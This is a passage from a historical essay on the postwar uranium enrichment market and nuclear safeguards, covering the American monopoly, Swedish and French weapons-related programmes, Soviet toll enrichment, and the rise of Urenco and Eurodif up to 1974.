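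Britain took at least one foreign order before then. According to the historian Thomas Jonter's *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*, Sweden ordered 40 tonnes of uranium enriched to between 1 and 2% from the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority in 1964. If the enrichment averaged 1.5% and the tails were 0.2%, the order came to about 49,000 SWU. That is less than half of what one large light-water reactor needs in a year, but Capenhurst, at 30,000 SWU a year, would have needed more than a year and a half to fill it. The American monopoly lasted through the 1960s partly because the one Western plant that might have challenged it for civil customers was small, expensive to run and reserved mainly for British use.

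### British and Canadian conditions

A country that bought a British reactor or Canadian uranium still had to accept inspection. According to a National Security Council progress report, by early 1957 Britain had included similar safeguards in its draft agreement with Japan and its draft research agreement with West Germany. Canada had formally told governments seeking its uranium that it planned to require safeguards in the sales contracts. Canada did this on its own initiative, which counts against the idea that Washington simply imposed its policy on Britain and Canada.

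The three governments then tried to agree on common terms. American and Canadian officials met in Ottawa on 5 and 6 November 1958, according to records enclosed with a State Department memorandum, Schaetzel (1958), in *Safeguards over the Exports of Nuclear Materials*. The three governments met in London with Australia and South Africa from 26 February to 3 March 1959. They discussed safeguards on their own sales and on IAEA projects, as the agency's staff were about to propose an inspection system. The National Security Archive's *Safeguards on Nuclear Exports* (1959), a declassified summary of the talks, describes them as informal and their conclusions as reached without commitment.

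The United States, Britain and Canada also lobbied together. Before one of the IAEA's general conferences, the State Department wrote in instructions, later published by the National Security Archive, that the "closest possible collaboration" with the British and Canadians was essential. It asked both governments to have their embassies join American embassies in approaching other countries. When the United States made an early attempt to interest the Soviet Union in uniform safeguards, the Soviets gave an evasive answer.

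These shared conditions reduced what a buyer could gain by going elsewhere. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an inspection burden of 20 on the natural-uranium reactor would cut its worth to the buyer from 70 to 50 and raise the American ceiling from 30 to 50. Britain and Canada therefore strengthened the American position while competing for the same customers.

The British reactors that Italian and Japanese buyers chose needed no enriched uranium, so the inspection conditions that suppliers shared explain those buyers' acceptance of inspection better than the US monopoly does. Both factors affected buyers of American reactors, because nobody else would fuel their reactors and they could not avoid inspection by choosing a British or Canadian type instead.

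The arrangement was fragile because any one seller could win business by relaxing its terms. Canadian officials thought it unfair that only uranium producers should bear the burden of safeguards and the possible commercial disadvantage, since reactors were just as essential to making plutonium. According to a record in the National Security Archive, a later Canadian reactor deal with India seemed to one American official to contain no safeguards at all. His Canadian counterpart told him that the head of the state reactor company had negotiated it before the foreign ministry knew. Norway had sold heavy water to Israel without safeguards, and the Swedish military hoped for the same treatment, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009).

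American officials were still worried about this in 1965. A background paper printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings, describes competition among suppliers over safeguards as a potential "major threat to the system". That November the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, pointed out that countries were building reactors outside international inspection, and that some uranium and plutonium processing plants were outside it too. Agreement among the main Western exporters had made inspection hard to avoid for a country that wanted to import a power station, but it did much less to restrain one that could build its own reactor and get what it lacked from a small supplier.

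### Sweden's uninspected alternative

Sweden was such a country, with large deposits of low-grade uranium in its shale. In 1947 the state and 24 companies founded AB Atomenergi to develop nuclear power. The company chose heavy-water reactors because they could burn Swedish uranium. The United States was not then exporting enriched uranium, and a Swedish enrichment plant would have been too expensive and difficult. In 1956 parliament approved a plan for five or six reactors within ten years, supplied as far as possible with Swedish uranium, heavy water and plutonium.

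AB Atomenergi also worked with the national defence research institute so that Sweden could make plutonium for weapons if parliament ever chose to. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, says the institute's scientists designed a programme for 100 tactical weapons. Sweden could not use inspected material for this, which gave it a clearer reason than most other buyers to object to inspection. AB Atomenergi's tasks therefore included finding what Jonter calls "inspection-free" heavy water.

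Even so, Sweden ran a 50-megawatt research reactor at Studsvik on American enriched uranium. From 1960 to 1972, one or two American officials came once or twice a year to inspect the material the United States had supplied. Jonter (1999), in *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (Sweden, the USA and nuclear energy), found that these were the only foreign inspections in Sweden in those years.

Supplying Sweden's power reactors with uninspected uranium was expensive. In 1957 AB Atomenergi decided to build a plant at Ranstad to produce 120 tonnes of uranium a year. Two years later an official inquiry estimated that Swedish uranium would cost 70% more than imports from the United States. Experts from the power industry preferred the imports, even with foreign inspection, but most of the inquiry's members wanted to go ahead with the plant for self-sufficiency, and parliament agreed. The plant was ready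 in 1965 but produced only about 213 tonnes in total, less than two years' output at the planned rate.

Avoiding inspection does not fully explain the 70% premium. Swedish politicians remembered wartime rationing and the Suez crisis of 1956, and also wanted an energy supply that no foreigner could interrupt. Britain paid a much smaller premium at Capenhurst for similar reasons.

Sweden's decision about heavy water is a cleaner test. In February 1959 Sweden had 36 tonnes, 26 of them American but free of inspection because of a gap in the American conditions. It expected to need another 70.5 tonnes of uninspected heavy water by 1963. AB Atomenergi considered making it in Sweden, but in October 1960 its managing director, Harry Brynielsson, said there was no civilian need for a plant. Sweden could import heavy water from the United States far more cheaply, as long as it used it only for peaceful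 purposes. A Swedish plant would have cost more and added little except the freedom to make bombs. The company abandoned the project in 1961.

### Cost and politics in the turn to light water

Sweden's heavy-water programme produced one working power station. Ågesta, south of Stockholm, opened in 1963 and supplied 55 megawatts of heat to a suburb and 10 megawatts of electricity. Its successor at Marviken, planned at 140 megawatts of electricity, ran into trouble because its designers wanted to superheat the steam inside the reactor. They thought this too risky with natural uranium, so they ordered enriched uranium from Britain in 1964. The order compromised the policy of relying on Swedish fuel.

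By then Swedish utilities were turning to light-water reactors. In 1965 a private consortium ordered a reactor of about 400 megawatts, Oskarshamn 1, from the Swedish manufacturer ASEA. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden* dates the order to 1966 and notes that this was the first Western light-water reactor designed and built without a licence from an American vendor. Sweden could therefore build the reactor itself but needed foreign enrichment to run it. In 1966 the United States guaranteed enough fuel for Sweden's first six power reactors until 1996, in return for a promise of peaceful use. The state utility Vattenfall ordered its own light-water reactor in 1968, and in 1970 the government abandoned Marviken before loading it with fuel.

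Cost largely explains the utilities' choice. They had no use for weapons material, and their experts had preferred inspected imports as early as 1959, when Sweden had not yet decided whether to build a bomb. The United States then cut the price of enriched uranium further. Bo Aler, who became AB Atomenergi's managing director in 1970, considered those cuts the main reason Marviken never operated. Marviken also had serious safety problems, because superheating could corrode the fuel and the reactor's power might have been hard to control. Removing the superheating equipment would have cost 40 million kronor and delayed the project by a couple of years.

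Cost is a weaker explanation for the government's change of course, because the government knew in 1959 that self-sufficiency would be expensive and chose it anyway. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965. The army and navy feared that nuclear weapons would take money from their budgets. In 1961 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told his foreign minister that he now thought a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. Once Sweden no longer wanted to keep the military option open, uninspected fuel mattered much less to the state, though it still wanted a secure energy supply.

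Jonter argues that the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium partly to prevent proliferation, since weapons-grade plutonium is harder to obtain from light-water reactors and buyers of the fuel had to promise not to use it for weapons. The price cuts also helped sell reactors, so it is hard to say how much each motive mattered. The United States won Sweden over by making enriched fuel cheap and promising to supply it for 30 years, which it would have had no reason to do if it had been relying on scarcity alone.

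Most buyers, like Sweden, chose light-water reactors, although British and Canadian reactors would have let them do without American enrichment. By 1979, according to Neff and Jacoby, the great majority of reactors in service around the world were light-water reactors, and only a few of those planned for the next decade would use natural uranium.

### From American to international inspectors

The United States already intended to hand inspection over to an international agency before it faced much competition. From 1956 its bilateral agreements provided for consultation about the handover. The IAEA first needed an inspection system, and in January 1961 its Board of Governors adopted one for reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat, despite many votes against. The board extended the system to larger reactors in February 1964 with no votes against. Inspectors were to visit more often as a reactor's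 capacity to produce fissile material rose, up to six times a year at 100 megawatts. The aim was to detect the loss of 200 grams of this material between visits, about 2% of what the Canadians had assumed a bomb would need.

Japan was the first country to move from American to IAEA inspection, under a three-way agreement signed in September 1963. Eleven more countries had followed by April 1965, including Argentina, Norway and South Africa.

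Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the AEC, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that international safeguards mattered more as nuclear knowledge and materials became available from countries other than the United States. American inspectors could inspect only what the United States had supplied and any plutonium made with it. A country that bought from several sellers could have faced several sets of inspectors, or it could have chosen the seller with the lightest rules. If every seller required IAEA inspection, none could compete by offering laxer inspection. By 1965 the Western suppliers were discussing such a policy, and Britain was transferring inspection under its own agreements to the IAEA.

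The United States also put pressure on reluctant buyers. Israel resisted IAEA inspection because it feared that unfriendly members of the agency would embarrass it by nominating inspectors whom it would have to refuse. Washington would extend Israel's agreement only for short periods until Israel accepted IAEA inspection, and then offered a ten-year extension. Israel could have got its enriched uranium through the IAEA but preferred to buy directly from the United States. Israel's acceptance is better evidence of American leverage than most of the signatures of 1955, because Israel had resisted. But Israel had already accepted American inspection, and the concession applied only to American supplies, chiefly a 5-megawatt reactor at Nahal Soreq. Israel's larger reactor, in the Negev desert, was outside the agreement.

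Some countries accepted inspection without such pressure. In January 1965 Indonesia received an American inspector well, and he accounted for all the fuel there, although relations with the United States were so bad that there was talk of a diplomatic break. The alliance explanation does not fit this case. Indonesia had only about 3 kg of American uranium-235 and a 250-kilowatt reactor, so it probably gave up very little by allowing the visit.

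The Yankee power station in Massachusetts, the largest of the American reactors that Washington had opened to the IAEA by 1965, could produce more than 100 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA inspected it three times in the first months, two of them without warning. When a congressman asked which other countries had volunteered their reactors in the same way, an AEC official answered that none had.

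Even Britain hesitated when the United States asked it in June 1965 to accept IAEA safeguards on everything the two countries transferred under a new bilateral agreement. The British called this a very difficult question, and by December they had offered only to send a team to Washington for more talks. Britain had its own enrichment plant and bombs, so it had less need than most buyers to agree. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA, told Congress that nearly all the reactors inspected so far were small, and that the real test would come over the next four or five years, when large power stations came under the system.

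## France and the Soviet Union: the first alternatives to US enrichment

Utilities that had chosen light-water reactors could reduce their dependence on the United States only by finding another enricher. France had been trying to become one since 1954. In 1968 the Soviet Union offered to enrich uranium for foreign power stations.

### The plant that Britain could not share

At the end of 1954 the French atomic energy commission (CEA) asked Britain for the technology to build a gaseous diffusion plant. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, writes that the British were very interested and wanted to sell France reactors in return. France needed the help because its nuclear programme was about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of the American one. Enrichment also took a lot of electricity. In 1956 the American enrichment plants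 used about 12% of the electricity generated in the United States.

In February 1955 the British told the French that the deal was impossible because the Americans had objected. The Americans based their objection on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States had promised not to give nuclear information to third parties without each other's consent. SIPRI notes that the United States had by then ended the cooperation promised at Quebec. Britain had built the Capenhurst enrichment plant without American help but still needed US consent to share its technology.

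Bertrand Goldschmidt, a CEA official who was present when the British gave their answer, took it as the first sign of American opposition to a French bomb. Skogmar thinks American control of enrichment technology had wider purposes. Both could be right, because a French enrichment plant would have weakened America's commanding position in nuclear power whatever the plant produced.

Goldschmidt had good reason for his suspicion, though. At the end of 1954 the French government had begun secret studies of a nuclear weapon and a nuclear submarine, and in May 1955 it set aside secret funds for them. France could get plutonium from its own natural-uranium reactors, but weapon designers much preferred highly enriched uranium for hydrogen bombs. An enrichment plant would also have given France fuel for civilian reactors.

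France kept seeking enrichment after the refusal. In March 1955 its national defence committee recognised that France could not carry out a complete military and civil programme alone, and told the foreign minister to seek partners for a European nuclear organisation.

### How cheap fuel discouraged a European plant

France wanted Euratom, then under negotiation, to build a joint enrichment plant. In 1956 the six future members made the plant one of the organisation's main tasks and set up a working group to choose a process. Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland later joined the research association that grew out of the working group. At the end of 1957 France was campaigning to start building a diffusion plant immediately, but the nine countries never built one. According to SIPRI, the main reason was the American offer of cheap and plentiful enriched uranium. Eisenhower had cut the price in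 November 1956, during the Euratom talks.

The United States could sell cheaply because, as Krass explains, it had written off the cost of its plants under military programmes. By law, the government had to recover only the cost of enrichment, not profit, taxes or insurance. The operator of a new European plant would have had to charge customers for the cost of building it.

Later prices suggest what independence cost. *Enrichment Supply and Technology Outside the United States* (Levin and Blumkin, 1977), a paper for the US government's energy research agency, reports that European enrichers were quoting about $100 per SWU at the end of 1976. A few years later Krass put the American price 20 to 30% below the European one. If both figures applied to the same year, a buyer would have paid an extra $20 to $30 per SWU to use a European plant, or $2.3 million to $3.5 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt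 reactor. The gap in the 1950s may have been quite different, but every cut in the American price widened it.

France needed partners' money to build an enrichment plant, but most of those partners wanted fuel for reactors, which the United States offered at a lower price. France also wanted material for weapons. American agreements prohibited that use, so discounted American fuel could not replace a French plant. The low price therefore protected the monopoly from competition by countries with civilian aims, but France continued alone because it also had military aims.

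France made another attempt in 1957, this time through defence ministries. West Germany and Italy agreed to provide money and technical support for a plant in France, under a secret arrangement that also covered the production of parts for nuclear weapons. Unlike the civilian project, which American prices had weakened, this one ended because General de Gaulle rejected the agreement when he came to power in 1958. He did not want to bring West Germany closer to nuclear arms.

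West Germany and Italy again proposed a common European plant at the end of 1966, but neither France nor Britain would share its diffusion technology with the Germans. Britain offered West Germany a purely commercial share in an enlarged Capenhurst plant, which the Germans did not want. France, which had suffered from American secrecy, now kept this technology secret from its neighbours, and that also helped to preserve the American monopoly.

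### Pierrelatte and the French bomb

De Gaulle's government decided in 1960 to build a national diffusion plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley. The United States strongly opposed it. Since 1958 American officials had hinted several times that they might eventually supply U-235 for French weapons. France built the plant anyway and started it up in stages between 1964 and 1967. The plant supplied the highly enriched uranium for the fission trigger of the first French hydrogen bomb, exploded in 1968. The trigger of the next one used only plutonium, so the uranium was probably less essential than the planners had believed.

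France's wish for a bomb explains Pierrelatte much better than any objection to inspectors in its power stations. Like Sweden's weapon planners, the French could not use safeguarded uranium in weapons, so their military programme needed another source. France did accept inspection of civilian material under its 1956 agreement with the United States and within Euratom.

France insisted on a boundary between civilian and military programmes. In February 1956 Prime Minister Guy Mollet said he would ask Euratom's members to renounce military uses of the atom. He changed his mind within about six months, under pressure from the armed forces, the CEA and others. The treaty that followed placed civilian material under Euratom's safeguards and left members free to run military programmes.

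France also cared about who controlled its nuclear program. Around 1980 it would not let the IAEA inspect its reprocessing plant at Marcoule, even when the fuel there came from Spain. Its decision to continue with Pierrelatte despite the American hints suggests that it did not want any foreign government deciding whether it got weapons material. But the United States had only hinted, and France might have responded differently to a firm offer.

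Pierrelatte was too small to loosen the American hold on the export market much. Krass puts its capacity at 300,000 to 600,000 SWU a year, against about 17 million for the three American plants before their expansion in the 1970s. If Pierrelatte had made only reactor fuel, it could have supplied three to five large light-water reactors. But even at 300,000 SWU a year, it could produce about 1.3 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium annually, enough for nearly 90 bombs at 15 kg each.

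Pierrelatte had no large civilian market at home, because the graphite reactors France was building in the 1960s ran on natural uranium. When France turned to light-water reactors at the end of the decade, it had to buy enrichment abroad. Levin and Blumkin counted four countries besides the United States that had more than a pilot plant at the start of 1977: Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union. Only the Soviet Union had spare capacity for foreign customers. Pierrelatte became commercially important later, when France used the same technology for the much larger Eurodif plant.

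### Moscow enters the market

The Soviet Union had surplus enrichment capacity for much the same reason as the United States in the 1950s. From the mid-1960s, Soviet weapons needed less newly enriched uranium, while capacity kept growing as engineers installed gas centrifuges (Bukharin 2004, *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*). The first large centrifuge plant began operating at Novouralsk, in the Urals, between 1962 and 1964.

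Western analysts knew little of this. In 1983 Krass still described the Soviet enterprise as a gaseous diffusion plant somewhere in Siberia, with an estimated capacity of 7 to 10 million SWU a year. There were actually four plants, and they were well on the way to replacing diffusion with centrifuges. By the late 1980s they could produce about 20 million SWU a year. Western governments therefore had a poor idea of how much a competitor might eventually sell.

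The Soviet Union announced in 1968 that it was ready to enrich uranium for foreign customers, and in 1971 it signed a contract with France. Neff and Jacoby date the first contracts with European utilities and reactor companies to 1970. Under these contracts the customer sent its own uranium to the Soviet Union and paid for the separative work, an arrangement called toll enrichment. The plant at Novouralsk installed equipment to load the enriched uranium hexafluoride into Western-type containers, and the first delivery to France left in 1973.

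France bypassed Euratom to make the purchase. Euratom's treaty gave its supply agency the exclusive right to contract for nuclear materials, so that no member would gain an advantage over the others in a shortage. The European Court of Justice ruled against France, but according to Neff and Jacoby the ruling had little effect. France had wanted a European plant when it could not afford its own, but it was much less willing to let a European agency buy on its behalf.

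*International contracts on uranium enrichment*, a 1973 CEA conference paper, describes enrichment contracts as strongly political because the US Atomic Energy Commission, as sole supplier, set both the price and the conditions of sale. It concludes that users had an interest in developing another source. The CEA itself wanted to become that source, but the paper does show that French officials saw the conditions as a drawback of the monopoly.

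President Nixon approved a neutral posture towards the Soviet sales after reviewing a study sent to him in December 1973, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 250*. The United States was now prepared to let its allies buy enrichment from its main adversary, although in 1955 it had stopped Britain from helping France to enrich uranium. The Soviet contracts, however, gave France only fuel, while the British deal would have given it a plant.

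Some potential customers considered the Soviet offer but did not accept it. A U.S. congressional subcommittee included a *Washington Post* article about the Japanese prime minister, headed "Tanaka Eyes Soviet Offer of Uranium", in the record of a 1973 hearing. By the end of 1976, however, Japan had ordered 10 million SWU from Eurodif and was not among the Soviet Union's known customers.

### Volumes, prices and market share

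Levin and Blumkin compiled a list of Soviet contracts from press reports in January 1977. The yearly averages in the last column assume even deliveries across the contract period.

| Buyer | Total, million SWU | Delivery years | Average per year, thousand SWU |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| West Germany | 6.22 | 1976–90 | 415 |
| Spain | 5.10 | 1978–86 | 567 |
| Italy | 3.92 | 1976–83 | 490 |
| France | 3.50 | 1979–83 | 700 |
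| Belgium | 1.30 | 1979–85 | 186 |
| Austria | 1.26 | 1978–87 | 126 |
| United Kingdom | 1.00 | 1981–90 | 100 |
| Finland | 0.62 | 1978–86 | 69 |
| Sweden | 0.60 | 1979–82 | 150 |
| **All nine** | **23.52** | **1976–90** | |

The list omits the French deliveries that began in 1973, and Neff and Jacoby date the start of deliveries under the European contracts to 1974. On these figures, deliveries would peak in 1981 and 1982, when all nine contracts overlapped, at about 2.8 million SWU a year, enough for 24 large reactors. This agrees well with press reports from prospective buyers that the Soviet Union would have at most 3 million SWU a year to sell abroad.

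In the early 1980s, Krass reported Soviet contracts with Western Europe for 37.8 million SWU between 1980 and 1990. The 1977 list implies only about 17 million for those years. Some of the difference may be contracts that the press had missed, but the Soviet Union had probably also won a good deal of new business since 1977.

The Soviet Union's share of the West European market is harder to establish. In May 1977 Joseph Nye, a senior State Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that two-thirds of the uranium fuelling West European power stations passed through Soviet plants. The Press' *Soviets’ $200M nuclear business* (1977) reports his testimony and says that Senator John Glenn, who was proposing narrow limits on who could buy American uranium, called the news a shock.

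Two other American assessments from 1979 reach similar conclusions. RAND's *Soviet nuclear energy* calls the Soviet Union the largest supplier of enrichment to Western Europe. Neff and Jacoby, more cautiously, expected Soviet supplies to be comparable with American ones over the next few years. The contracts on the 1977 list would have met about two-fifths of the 1980 needs that Krass gives for France and for West Germany. Around half is therefore a reasonable estimate of the Soviet share of West European supply in the peak years, with two-thirds as the upper end.

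This is consistent with the estimate that the United States still met about 90% of demand outside the centrally planned economies. That figure includes Japanese power stations as well as American ones, which used far more fuel than those of any European country. The United States had lost its monopoly in Western Europe but still had a near-monopoly elsewhere.

Nye said that the Soviet Union charged less than the United States for enrichment, and Neff and Jacoby describe its prices as reportedly slightly below the American ones. If the American price was $75 per SWU and the Soviet discount was 5%, both rough guesses, a utility with a 1,000-megawatt reactor would have saved about $440,000 a year. Nye put Soviet enrichment business with Western Europe at about $200 million. At those prices, that would buy nearly three million SWU, about three times the deliveries scheduled for 1977, so his figure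 probably covered more than one year.

### Who inspected Soviet-enriched fuel

Most of these buyers had the same inspectors whether they used Soviet or American enrichment. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy and, from 1973, the United Kingdom belonged to Euratom, which inspected their civilian nuclear material whoever had enriched it. In 1973 the members without nuclear weapons also signed an agreement, in force from 1977, under which the IAEA would verify Euratom's inspections. The text published by Euratom lists Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Austria, Finland and Sweden came under IAEA safeguards as parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

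Inspection in these countries therefore depended on treaties between governments rather than on each purchase of fuel. Skogmar concludes that Euratom became, in the long run, a way to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The neighbours who wanted this assurance would have wanted it whether the uranium was enriched in the United States or the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons not to compete by offering uninspected fuel. It had helped China build a diffusion plant until 1959. China finished the plant alone and used the enriched uranium in its first bomb, in 1964. SIPRI calls this a traumatic experience, after which the Soviet Union exported no more enrichment technology. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union also had to require IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material it exported. When the main suppliers began meeting in London in 1975 to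 discuss common export terms, it sided with the United States against France, West Germany and Japan in favouring tighter limits on sensitive technology.

The Soviet Union was more lenient about spent fuel with Western Europe than with its allies. Socialist countries had to return spent fuel made from Soviet uranium, so they could not keep the plutonium in it. SIPRI notes that the Soviet Union did not require this of West European countries that bought enrichment. Finland was probably a partial exception, because it had to return fuel from its Soviet-supplied reactors. The other West European buyers kept their plutonium and avoided the say over reprocessing that American agreements normally gave the United States.

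That freedom may have been valuable, but it is unlikely to explain the contracts on the 1977 list. Levin and Blumkin finished their paper a week before President Carter took office. All sides expected commercial reprocessing until his administration turned against it, and a 1978 law then required every agreement to make reprocessing subject to American consent. Looser terms on plutonium could help to explain the growth in Soviet sales after 1977, though Krass does not say how much of that growth came from buyers seeking those terms.

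Toll enrichment also limited how many conditions a buyer could avoid, because the customer supplied the uranium and the country that had mined it often set its own terms. By the end of 1976, for example, Canada was demanding a veto over the reprocessing of its uranium. Some of the uranium that passed through Soviet plants came from the United States or was stored there, according to Nye. South African uranium enriched in the Soviet Union came under a Soviet bilateral safeguards agreement, according to Neff and Jacoby, just as it came under an American one if enriched in the United States.

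### What the buyers gained

The clearest gain for buyers was a second supplier. West Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden all bought Soviet enrichment while keeping American contracts. Splitting orders makes much more sense as protection against a strike, an accident or a change of policy in one of the two supplier countries than as a way to escape American conditions, because the American fuel would have kept the American agreement in force.

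The terms of the Soviet contracts also suggest that buyers wanted assured supply more than a lower price. Buyers committed to fixed quantities on fixed dates, whereas the older American contracts supplied whatever a particular reactor turned out to need. Italy accepted an average of 490,000 SWU a year from the Soviet Union when, by Krass's account, its reactors needed only a few hundred thousand. It had planned for many more reactors than it built. A small discount could hardly have made up for buying fuel it did not need, so Italy was probably paying for assurance.

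The Soviet Union, the large second enricher, also required safeguards, and it began selling only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty had opened for signature. West European governments therefore never had the chance to choose between inspected American fuel and uninspected Soviet fuel. Their continued acceptance of inspection after Soviet sales began is thus weaker evidence than it first appears that inspection no longer depended on the US monopoly.

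Spain came closest to such a choice. It had joined neither Euratom nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it was unhappy with American supply conditions, and it ordered more Soviet enrichment than any country except West Germany. Krass thought its nuclear policy aimed at independence from the United States. Yet by the early 1980s the IAEA was reportedly about to extend its safeguards to effectively all of Spain's nuclear fuel and installations, apart from the Spanish fuel at Marcoule. Soviet supply gave Spain a way to rely less on the United States, but Spain still had to accept inspectors.

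## Urenco, Eurodif and the closing of the US order book

Soviet contracts gave West European utilities a second source of enrichment, but from another superpower. Two groups of governments also set out to enrich uranium in Western Europe. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1970 to use gas centrifuges, and France led the founding of Eurodif in 1973 to use gaseous diffusion. Neither could deliver much before 1979, so for most of the decade they mattered mainly because buyers expected to be able to buy from them soon.

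### Two European enrichers

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a cylinder at high speed, and the heavier molecules, which contain U-238, collect nearer the wall. One machine separates the isotopes far better than one pass through a diffusion barrier and uses much less electricity. But each machine handles very little gas, so a plant needs many machines. Levin and Blumkin describe a planned Japanese pilot plant with about 7,000 machines and a capacity of 50,000 SWU a year. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would need the output of more than 16,000 machines.

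An owner can start with a small centrifuge plant and add to it, whereas a diffusion plant has to be huge to be economical. This made centrifuges commercially attractive, but it also put enrichment within reach of more countries. According to SIPRI, the AEC made its centrifuge research secret in 1960 and asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same.

Those three governments pooled their work under the Treaty of Almelo. The treaty set up a Joint Committee to decide on safeguards, plant sites and technology transfers to other countries, and each government has a veto. A Urenco customer therefore had to satisfy all three governments, any one of which could hold out for stricter terms.

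Eurodif grew out of a study group that the French atomic energy commission organised. France wanted a large plant under its own control, and needed partners to put up money and promise to buy the output. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands left the group in May 1973 to concentrate on Urenco. Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden stayed. Construction began at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, in July 1974.

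Sweden soon withdrew as well, and Iran took over its 10%. SIPRI dates the purchase to 1975, and the Washington Institute dates it to 1974. According to the Washington Institute, Iran also lent Eurodif $1 billion, and later another $180 million, in return for a contract to receive enriched uranium. Iran held its shares through a joint company in which France had 60%, so it had no independent say over the plant. It never received the uranium. Iran stopped paying after the 1979 revolution, and France and Iran argued about the loan for more than a decade.

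The table gives the two companies' plans as Levin and Blumkin reported them in January 1977. The last column assumes 117,000 SWU a year for each 1,000-megawatt reactor.

| Plant | Capacity, SWU a year | Expected date | Large reactors supplied |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Urenco, three pilot plants | 64,000 | Already running | About half of one |
| Urenco, two demonstration plants | 400,000 | 1979 | 3 |
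| Urenco, total after first expansion | 2.1 million | 1982 | 18 |
| Urenco, total after second expansion | 10 million | 1985 to 1988 | 85 |
| Eurodif, Tricastin | 10.8 million | 1979 to 1982 | 92 |

Urenco made its first commercial deliveries in 1976 but remained a minor supplier for years. Eurodif was the main challenge to the United States because its one plant would have about half the American capacity.

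The gap between European and American prices was even wider at first, so customers did not choose Urenco to save money. Early in 1975, Urenco was already quoting about $100 per SWU, while the AEC's charge under its new long-term contracts was $42.10, according to GAO, though it was due to rise.

### The offer of 1971

In 1971 the United States offered to discuss sharing gaseous diffusion, the technology it had stopped Britain from giving to France in 1955. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1971), the US government was prepared to hold exploratory talks with Britain, the European Communities and their members, Canada, Australia and Japan about making the technology available for multinational plants outside the United States.

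SIPRI notes that the offer came only after European projects had made progress and the Soviet Union had signed its contract with France. Neff and Jacoby see the offer partly as an attempt to limit the spread of the centrifuge, which American officials thought more dangerous than diffusion. A multinational plant using American technology would presumably also have carried American conditions on safeguards and left Washington with some influence over a competitor it could no longer prevent.

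The Europeans distrusted the terms. They would have received diffusion technology, which was older and used more electricity than centrifuges, while the Americans seemed likely to learn more about European centrifuges than they taught about diffusion. The United States also wanted to protect its sales of components to any new plant and to keep selling enrichment in every market, so a European plant would have had to buy equipment from its largest competitor and could not have kept that competitor out of its home market.

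Neff and Jacoby conclude that these terms reinforced a suspicion abroad that American talk of security was a cover for commercial ambition. Officials in Washington disagreed among themselves and the United States dropped the idea, so the Europeans did not have to refuse.

The suspicion had some basis, but the two motives are hard to separate. The same enrichment plants earned money and gave the United States influence over other countries' nuclear programmes, so a policy that protected the income also protected the influence. A buyer who thought inspection was partly a commercial device would have minded it more, even if the inspectors did nothing different.

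### Eight years' notice, then no new orders

American enrichment had been convenient as well as cheap. The AEC had usually wanted a contract about a year before the first delivery, and under its older "requirements" contracts the customer settled the delivery schedule only six months ahead.

In 1973 the AEC replaced its earlier contracts with fixed-commitment contracts. A utility had to sign eight years before its first fuel delivery and commit to at least ten years' supply, with heavy penalties for cancelling or postponing. The AEC wanted to plan production with more certainty and hoped private companies would build the next American plants. Since reactors are often finished years late, the new terms shifted much of the risk of delay to the customers.

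The AEC set two deadlines for the changeover. Reactors that needed their first fuel before July 1978 had to have contracts by the end of 1973, and those that needed it from July 1978 to June 1982 had to have them by 30 June 1974.

In March 1974 the AEC's Brussels office reported that few Europeans wanted the new contracts, partly because they preferred to wait for Urenco and Eurodif. At the end of May it still expected requests for only seven reactors. By the deadline a month later it had 33 from Western Europe, including ten from West Germany, eight from France and seven from Spain.

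GAO gave several possible reasons for the rush. Urenco's expansion looked likely to slip. After the 1973 oil crisis, France had enlarged its nuclear programme beyond what its share of Eurodif could supply, and it may not have wanted to rely more heavily on the Soviet Union. The Europeans wanted their own enrichment, but when it seemed likely to come late, they went back to the United States and accepted its conditions. This is some of the best evidence that buyers still depended heavily on American enrichment in 1974, although these buyers were afraid of a fuel shortage and nobody had offered them a choice about inspection.

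The AEC could not meet the demand. It estimated that its three plants could support 290,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, or 320,000 if it used more natural uranium and did less separative work on each kilogram. Neff and Jacoby report that by July 1974 it had signed fixed-commitment contracts for 166,000 megawatts, of which 42,000 were foreign. The older contracts covered another 107,000, bringing the total to 273,000. Requests for a further 91,000 megawatts, 75,000 of them foreign, were pending. Together, the contracts and requests came to 364,000 megawatts, 44,000 more than the plants could support even at the higher estimate.

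The AEC had stopped signing contracts on 9 June. It made exceptions for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, because President Nixon had promised fuel for them. He had promised fuel for two of the four on his tour of the Middle East that month. American utilities with pending requests had to wait.

The agreements for cooperation promised foreign buyers "equitable access" to American enrichment, which officials had always explained as meaning first come, first served. On that basis Japan would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it had requested, and Western Europe one of 33. The government therefore changed the rule. It took six contracts from Japan and gave two each to France and West Germany, one to Spain and one to Puerto Rico. It also moved Mexico up the queue because of an earlier commitment through the IAEA.

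In August all 15 American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones received firm contracts. The AEC offered the other 45 foreign customers conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium in American reactors. That would free enough enrichment to supply them. Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers "in any event". The AEC then closed its order book. Only 27 of the 45 conditional contracts were signed. Customers later cancelled 25 of them, in some cases because they had taken over another customer's firm contract. The last two, both South Korean, became ordinary contracts.

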